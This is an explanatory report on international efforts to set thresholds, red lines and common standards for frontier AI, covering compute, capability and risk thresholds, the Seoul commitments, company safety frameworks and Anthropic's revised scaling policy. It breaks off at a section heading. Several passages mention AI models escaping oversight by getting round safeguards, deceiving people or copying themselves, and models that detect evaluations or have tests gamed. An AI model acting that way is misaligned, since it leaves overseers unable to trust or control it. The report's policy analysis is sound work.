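# How the UN, the G7, the OECD and the AI summits try to set thresholds, red lines and common standards for advanced AI

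## Thresholds, red lines, standards and the bodies that set them

Since 2023, governments have used the United Nations (UN), the G7 group of large rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a series of international AI summits to seek common rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They want to settle when such a model becomes too dangerous to build or release without further precautions, what nobody should ever do with one, and how developers should test their models and report the results. Nearly everything they have agreed so far is non-binding, so there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

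Three terms recur in these negotiations. A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which extra safeguards, a review or a halt is required. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is off limits whatever its benefits. A common standard is a definition, test method or reporting format that several countries or companies share.

### One danger under each kind of rule

One worry is that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge also has good uses. A model that helps researchers design medicines may also help terrorists design toxins.

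Under a threshold, a developer may keep training and selling a model as long as tests show that it gives an untrained person little help with a dangerous task. Once the model reaches a stated level of help, the developer must act, for instance by blocking certain answers, guarding the model's files against theft or delaying release. The developer may sell the model once those safeguards are in place.

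A red line prohibits something outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that states should ban some risks instead of trying to manage them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but allows peaceful research. An AI red line modelled on it could forbid anyone to use AI to make a biological weapon, which would be easy to write but would add little to existing law. A stricter red line could forbid the release of any model able to give a novice serious help, but somebody would then have to decide how much help is serious. Companies and governments often speak of "meaningful uplift", a phrase that Jackson and colleagues consider too imprecise for consistent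 enforcement. A red line that applies to models, as opposed to their users, therefore usually depends on a threshold.

A common standard would specify which tasks the test subjects attempt, which tools the model may use and how the laboratory reports the result, so that officials in London and Beijing could compare their findings. It would not itself permit or forbid anything. Without such a standard, two governments could agree to the same threshold but reach opposite conclusions about whether a model had crossed it.

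### Compute thresholds

The simplest thresholds count the calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law has a line at 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to do the counting. For many large language models a rough formula is enough:

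training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Doubling the number of tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

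Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed used. In one of the European Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use come to about 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company has to plan a run of that size, and it can work out the total before it starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as the main merit of compute thresholds and recommends them as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

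However, the compute count is imprecise. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a reported 1.2 × 10^25 could mean anything from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The total also depends on what developers have to include. They must count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. They need not count failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The distillation exemption matters because distillation can take very little compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

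The larger difficulty is that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission can still designate it for the stricter rules. A small specialised model could matter more for biological weapons risk than a large chatbot, and a threshold based on compute alone would miss it.

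Compute thresholds become less reliable every year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Epoch AI's essay estimates that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, but acknowledges that the evidence is weak. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates between threefold and sixtyfold. At tenfold, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 a year from now. The same drop would take about two years at threefold and about seven months at sixtyfold. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models, and eventually dangerous training runs would fit on computers too small for anyone to monitor. A fixed threshold would also cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models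 above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, far more than the handful of exceptional systems the threshold was meant to cover.

More compute does not always mean a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results on many useful tasks by putting more effort into post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

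The training total also excludes inference, the computation a model uses while it runs. Recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and more inference tends to produce better answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warned that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like a 10^27 model if it used 10,000 times more inference. An attacker who needs good answers to only a few questions could perhaps afford that much inference.

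Later data suggest a smaller effect. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to reach a score that 10^25 models reached with 111,300, so making up for a tenfold gap in training took about 14 times as many tokens. (The post gives a higher ratio, which its token counts do not support.) The gains also levelled off, and models with more training stayed ahead at every inference budget. A gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute therefore looks realistic, and Ord's thousandfold increase much less so. But a tenfold increase is enough to close the gap between ESM3's training run and the European threshold, or between the European threshold and the Californian one.

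Ord does not conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. Proposals differ on how to use the thresholds. Koessler's group would use them only to select models for scrutiny, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed an international ban on all training above 10^24 FLOP.

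### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Leading developers have mostly chosen this kind of threshold for their safety frameworks, the published policies in which a company says which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better guide to danger than training compute and much easier to assess than risk itself, and would make capability thresholds the main trigger for safeguards.

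Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it raises a novice's chance of completing the key steps towards a biological weapon by at least ten percentage points. To test this, an evaluator would need to give harmless stand-in tasks to two groups of untrained people, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare how many succeed. A high score on a biology exam would not be enough. If 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 25 out of 100 succeed with it, the measured difference is 15 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points. The trial therefore shows that the model helps, but not that it helps by at least ten points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to roughly 12 to 18 points, and the evaluator could say that the model has crossed the threshold.

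Besides producing numbers, the test must use stand-in tasks that resemble the real ones, including the laboratory work that written instructions do not teach. The model also has to perform at full strength, with the tools and inference budget that a determined user would give it, because a negative result means little if the model performed below its ability. Experts at a workshop convened by Jackson and colleagues raised the problem of models that can tell when they are being evaluated. They also worried about developers gaming the tests, and about benchmarks too easy to distinguish between current models.

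Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would leave out most of the factors that determine whether they lead to harm, such as how many people want to cause it, whether those people can get access to the model, and how good the defences are. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting these thresholds have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and have paid less attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants. It can also unintentionally set thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, at quite different levels of risk.

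### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit directly on expected harm. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1 deaths a year. A regulator with a limit of 0.05 would demand safeguards that at least halve the risk, and one with a limit of 0.5 would let the activity go ahead. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of a single death also comes to 0.1, but few people would regard the two risks as equivalent. Regulators who set limits on fatalities mostly use several pairs of likelihood and severity, not a single product.

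Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

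The same arithmetic applies to an attack with AI help. If ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000, as in the accident above. A model that triples each group's chance of success raises the expected deaths from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. But nobody knows how many groups there are, or how likely they would be to succeed without AI. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and put a probability on each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this can't be done for general-purpose AI, because people use it for an open-ended range of tasks. The baseline is also becoming harder to measure as attackers use AI for more of their work.

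*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework has yet defined an acceptable level of AI risk in measurable terms. A company that has to name its limit beforehand cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is tolerable, but it may understate the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that problem and suggest a compromise: society decides how much risk it will accept, analysts estimate which capabilities would exceed that level, and most decisions are then based on capability tests. They also think that governments, not companies, are the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much.

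### The forums

No international body has general authority over AI. Governments have used the ones they already had, and added the summits.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Permanent staff? | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; many texts pass without a vote | Yes, the UN Secretariat | Not on AI policy; its resolutions are recommendations to states |
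| UN Security Council | 15 states, of which China, France, Russia, the UK and the US are permanent | Nine votes in favour and, on matters of substance, no veto by a permanent member | Yes, the UN Secretariat | Yes, all UN members, through decisions on peace and security |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU takes part | Consensus | No; the presidency rotates yearly | No |
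| G20 | 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | No; the presidency rotates yearly | No |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries (2024) | Consensus | Yes, in Paris | Its Decisions bind members; its Recommendations, including the one on AI, do not |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | A committee of ministers adopts treaties by a two-thirds majority | Yes, in Strasbourg | Only the states that ratify its treaties |
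| AI summits | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | The host drafts and negotiates; each government chooses whether to endorse | No; the host's officials do the work | No |

The Security Council is the only body in the table that could impose an AI rule on every country. It did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws against non-state groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions, so it could adopt a binding AI rule only if both supported it or at least abstained.

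In the other forums, broader membership makes agreement harder. The G7 can settle a text within months because its members are few and broadly like-minded, but they do not include China or India. The General Assembly includes every UN member state, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) records repeated opposition to its AI resolutions from Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. The smaller forums have extended their reach by inviting non-members to sign up. By 2024 the OECD's Recommendation on AI had 47 adherents, compared with the organisation's 38 members, and a "Friends Group" of 54 states and the EU had formed around the G7's work.

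Companies, academics and campaigners attend most of these meetings, which are usually called "multi-stakeholder". Natorski finds that governments still control the agenda, the negotiations and how agreements are carried out. At the OECD, a mixed group of experts wrote the first draft of the Recommendation, but government committees then developed and adopted it, with a chairman who wanted a text that the United States could accept. The Council of Europe also consulted widely on its AI convention, but member and observer states held the most sensitive talks in private at the request of the United States.

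### Treaties, resolutions, declarations and codes

These bodies produce several kinds of text. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, binds the states that formally consent to it, usually by ratifying it after a vote at home. Signing alone is normally not enough, and many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. A resolution is a formal decision of an international body, and its force depends on which body passed it. The Security Council's Resolution 1540 is binding, but the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI, including one led by the United States and one led by China, are not.

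A declaration sets out what the governments behind it believe or intend. The one from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, acknowledged that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China supported it, but it did not legally oblige any government to act. A code of conduct is more practical because it lists what an organisation should do, such as testing a model before release. Governments often write one for companies to adopt voluntarily, as the G7 did in 2023. The G7 added that jurisdictions could apply its code in their own ways.

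Governments have several reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. Ratification is slow, and in the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Technical limits also go out of date quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a treaty limit of 10^25 FLOP could be obsolete before enough parliaments had approved it, though negotiators can reduce this problem by letting a technical committee revise the figure. Verifying that others are keeping their promises is a harder obstacle, because a state that cannot see what is running in a rival's data centres has good reason not to limit its own work. Many governments also want to keep control of their own AI policy. During the UN's talks on a digital compact, the G77 group of developing countries and China insisted on a process led by states, in which other participants would respect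 national laws.

A non-binding declaration can bring in countries that would never sign a treaty and get them used to the same vocabulary, but it gives other countries few ways to hold them to their commitments. A government that ignores a declaration may face criticism at the next summit, and a new government can drop its predecessor's promise without notifying anyone.

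## The Seoul summit's promise to define thresholds for severe risk

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first of the AI summits. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

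The governments worried that people might misuse frontier AI or that developers might fail to control it. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ from country to country. They also urged developers to test their models and to be open about how they would handle dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains no threshold and no plan to set one, which probably made it easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept.

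The plan came six months later, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies made a set of commitments on 21 May 2024, and ministers issued a statement the next day. Both texts deal with thresholds, but the companies promised much more than the governments did.

### The ministers' plan

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The list is close to Bletchley's, but adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, Ireland and China.

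The ministers wanted to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such a risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Or it might be able, or inclined, to escape human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks, which were prominent at Bletchley.

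An official applying this to a real model would have to supply nearly all the detail. "Meaningfully assist" has the same weakness as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues consider too imprecise to enforce. The ministers listed factors that an assessment could consider, including the model's capabilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it, but they did not say how much any of these should count.

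The promise comes near the end of the ministers' statement, where they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This wording did not require governments to produce a proposal by then or to adopt any that emerged. The ministers did not appoint a group to draft proposals, and the summits have no permanent staff to do the work or check on its progress.

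The British government described the agreement in firmer terms in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which says that countries agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text does not call the thresholds "shared", and it leaves open whether each country might have its own.

China signed neither Seoul text. Its officials attended the ministers' session in person and joined the discussion, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreement. In its press release, the British government described China as engaged and said it looked forward to more cooperation, but did not explain why China had not signed. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did join the companies' commitments.

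### The companies' commitments

The other fifteen companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. All sixteen promised that by the summit in France they would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses.

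| Clause | What the company promises | Who judges whether it has done so |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company, which should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain them, and monitor how close its models are | The company, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
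| III | To describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds | The company |
| IV | To continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, and otherwise not to develop or deploy the model at all | The company |
| V | To keep improving its methods and take account of new science and standards | The company |
| VI | To assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed for all this | The company |
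| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and give governments or other trusted bodies more detail | The company, which decides what is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all" | Anyone can see whether it has published an explanation |

Clauses II and IV contain the main commitments. A company whose model reaches the threshold may still release it if the company concludes that its safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, clause IV commits the company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The clause makes no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead.

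But each company chooses its own threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards suffice. The government of the country where it is headquartered may offer a view but cannot overrule it. Zhipu is headquartered in China, so the text gives the Chinese government an advisory role in an arrangement it never joined. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach to any of the eight clauses, as long as they told the public and gave reasons.

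Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to define the level at which risks become severe. Clause II asks companies to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements that bind their home governments. An agreement between governments on what counts as severe risk would have given companies a standard to align with.

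### What became of the governments' promise

Governments had not agreed on any thresholds before the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and they adopted none there. As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have adopted a shared threshold for severe risk of the kind planned in Seoul. The nearest equivalent is the EU's compute threshold, which applies in all 27 member states, but EU legislators had settled on it before the Seoul summit.

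Part of the difficulty is technical. Two years after Seoul, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to model AI risk, including which method suits which danger. Engineers in other industries use several methods. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, an event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, and a Bayesian network links many uncertain factors and updates the odds as evidence arrives. The data are also weak. Incident records, for example, rarely include what AI contributed to an attack. To define a threshold for severe risk, ministers would have had to choose a method and then agree on the numbers to put into it.

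Governments could have started with a rough threshold and revised it, so technical difficulty is only part of the explanation. The Seoul plan did not make anyone responsible for proposing a threshold.

At least one government has acted alone, without an international threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, using an export-control directive and citing national security. Other governments had no agreed test for judging whether the order was justified.

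### Which companies published a framework

The companies had a clearer task than the governments and the same deadline. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR, a research group that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, had counted twelve published frameworks, with xAI's still in draft (METR, 2025). Nine months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) again counted twelve.

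By then there were 20 signatories, because Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax had joined the original sixteen. An undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows where each one stood:

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing AI governance; Samsung, a framework for AI on its devices |
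| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had therefore done what they promised, at least on paper, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

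Publishing a document was only the first part of the promise. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen had not met every component of the commitments. The companies it named included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, as well as Mistral, which had not.

In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not. The commitments let companies define thresholds in other ways, so this alone does not put the three in breach. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had therefore written down both halves of clause IV. The number may well be lower now, because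 Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR examined, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gave a harsher assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

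The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies not doing things that at least one competitor has already put in writing. The researchers acknowledge that reactor operators have had decades to develop their rules. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

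The companies received some of their lowest marks on things they had promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is close to the commitment in clause II. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. Most did not commit themselves on major decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

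The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026 with the help of seven outside reviewers. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safety. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without top executives' approval. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

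These grades need careful interpretation. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- despite having no frameworks, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. The institute's criticisms of particular companies are more informative than the grades, and they largely agree with SaferAI's findings, which used a different method.

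### The same danger under different thresholds

The Seoul commitments let each company write its own thresholds, so a model that one company would treat as dangerous might be acceptable to another. METR has collected the companies' definitions. Six of those for biological weapons follow. They date from December 2025, and most also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | The model crosses the threshold if... | Compared with |
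|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated in the definition |
| OpenAI ("High") | it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
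| Microsoft ("High") | it gives meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Not stated in the definition |
| Amazon | it can teach a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools, such as internet search |
| xAI | it answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | No comparison |

The baseline, shown in the last column, can affect whether a model's help counts as meaningful. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a set of stand-in tasks with the tools of 2021, 22% with everything on the internet today, including rival chatbots, and 25% with a new model. Against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the new model adds 15 percentage points, which would probably count as meaningful help. If Amazon counts rival chatbots among existing tools, the model adds only 3 points against its baseline,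 which might not count.

A baseline that includes rival models also moves over time. Five successive releases could each raise the novices' success rate by 3 points, for a total of 15, without any single release looking dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by fixing their baselines in the past, but those baselines become harder to measure as AI use spreads.

xAI's threshold measures something else altogether. It tests how often the model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes as long as it usually declines to share it. At a 4% answer rate the model is within the limit, but someone who puts 50 restricted questions to it can expect about two answers. The advantage is precision. Anyone with the question set could check xAI's figure, whereas two competent evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic's "significantly help" applies.

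The companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's was a model that could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Microsoft's "High" level, which a model could reach long before Google DeepMind's threshold, required only that it finish a range of general tasks worth several days of human work.

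OpenAI set a threshold for cyberattacks at automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If that account is right, Mythos would have crossed OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos without having a cyber threshold, so its judgement at the time mattered more than any threshold it had set in advance. The episode is reassuring evidence of Anthropic's caution, but it gives much less reason to rely on thresholds.

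### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework is the best test of clause IV because the company made the clearest promise to stop and then withdrew it. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model reached the weapons threshold in the table above, Anthropic had to strengthen its protection of the model's files against theft and its defences against misuse.

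If its safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when the company's progress got ahead of its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. For example, if tests had shown a new model approaching the weapons threshold while the security team needed another three months, then on the plain reading Anthropic would have paused for those three months, even if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

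On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0 without that pledge. Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports that allows for external review. The company's commitments relating to competitors are in an appendix. Anthropic had released three more versions by 26 May.

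The company's main reason was a collective action problem. In GovAI's summary, catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If four companies are close to building a dangerous model and the most careful one stops, one of the other three will still build it. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

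The strength of this argument depends on how close the competitors are. A company could pause for three months and remain ahead if it led by a year, but not if it led by three weeks. Anthropic also already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and almost any company in a race could use the same reasoning to avoid almost any burdensome precaution.

People close to the policy disagree about how firm the pledge had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change on the grounds that the company could always revise the policy. It says earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had made a binding commitment. Commenters on the forum LessWrong cited an earlier piece about such commitments,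 which described companies delaying a model "if needed" until the safeguards were in place. One granted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read into it an exception for cases where others were not delaying.

Critics reply that a threshold is of little use to outsiders unless it commits the company to a specific response in advance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute spoke of a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Stelling's group had warned in December 2025 that companies which measure their risk against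 their competitors' could end up lowering standards together. When several companies make their pledges conditional on one another, each can cite the others as its reason for not stopping.

After the change, the institute still gave Anthropic's safety framework its highest grade and credited the company for committing to third-party audits. Audits and risk reports may well give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but outsiders cannot learn from them what the company will do if the findings are bad.

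It is also unclear whether the new policy is compatible with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. Clause IV makes no exception based on what competitors do. But the signatories also said that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any changes, and Anthropic published an explanation. No government or other body has the authority to settle the question.

Later in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers all depend on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to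 have proposals for the trigger by February 2025.

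## The Paris and New Delhi summits

The French government planned the AI Action Summit to be much broader than the summits at Bletchley and in Seoul. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It drew participants from more than 100 countries and had separate tracks on subjects such as innovation, culture and the future of work. A year later Modi hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the series in the Global South. It lasted most of a week and included a trade exhibition with over 300 exhibitors. One of the summit's seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

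As the meetings grew, their final texts had less and less to say about severe risk.

| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries behind the main text | 28 | 27 | 58 | 89 (late Feb 2026) |
| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China only | All three |
| Severe risk from frontier models | Possible "catastrophic" harm | Two examples of dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
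| Thresholds | None | A plan to develop proposals | None | None |
| Testing | Urges developers to test their models | Companies promise to assess risks before release | Nothing | A voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |

### The Paris statement

The Paris summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate document.) In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability and international coordination. They also announced practical projects, including a platform to support AI in the public interest and an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency.

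The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (such as disinformation). They did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or the Seoul plan for thresholds. The Paris summit was also the companies' deadline for publishing safety frameworks, but the statement does not list which companies had met it.

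Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are also missing from the list of signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but the list does not show whether these four refused or took no part.

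### Why Britain and the United States refused

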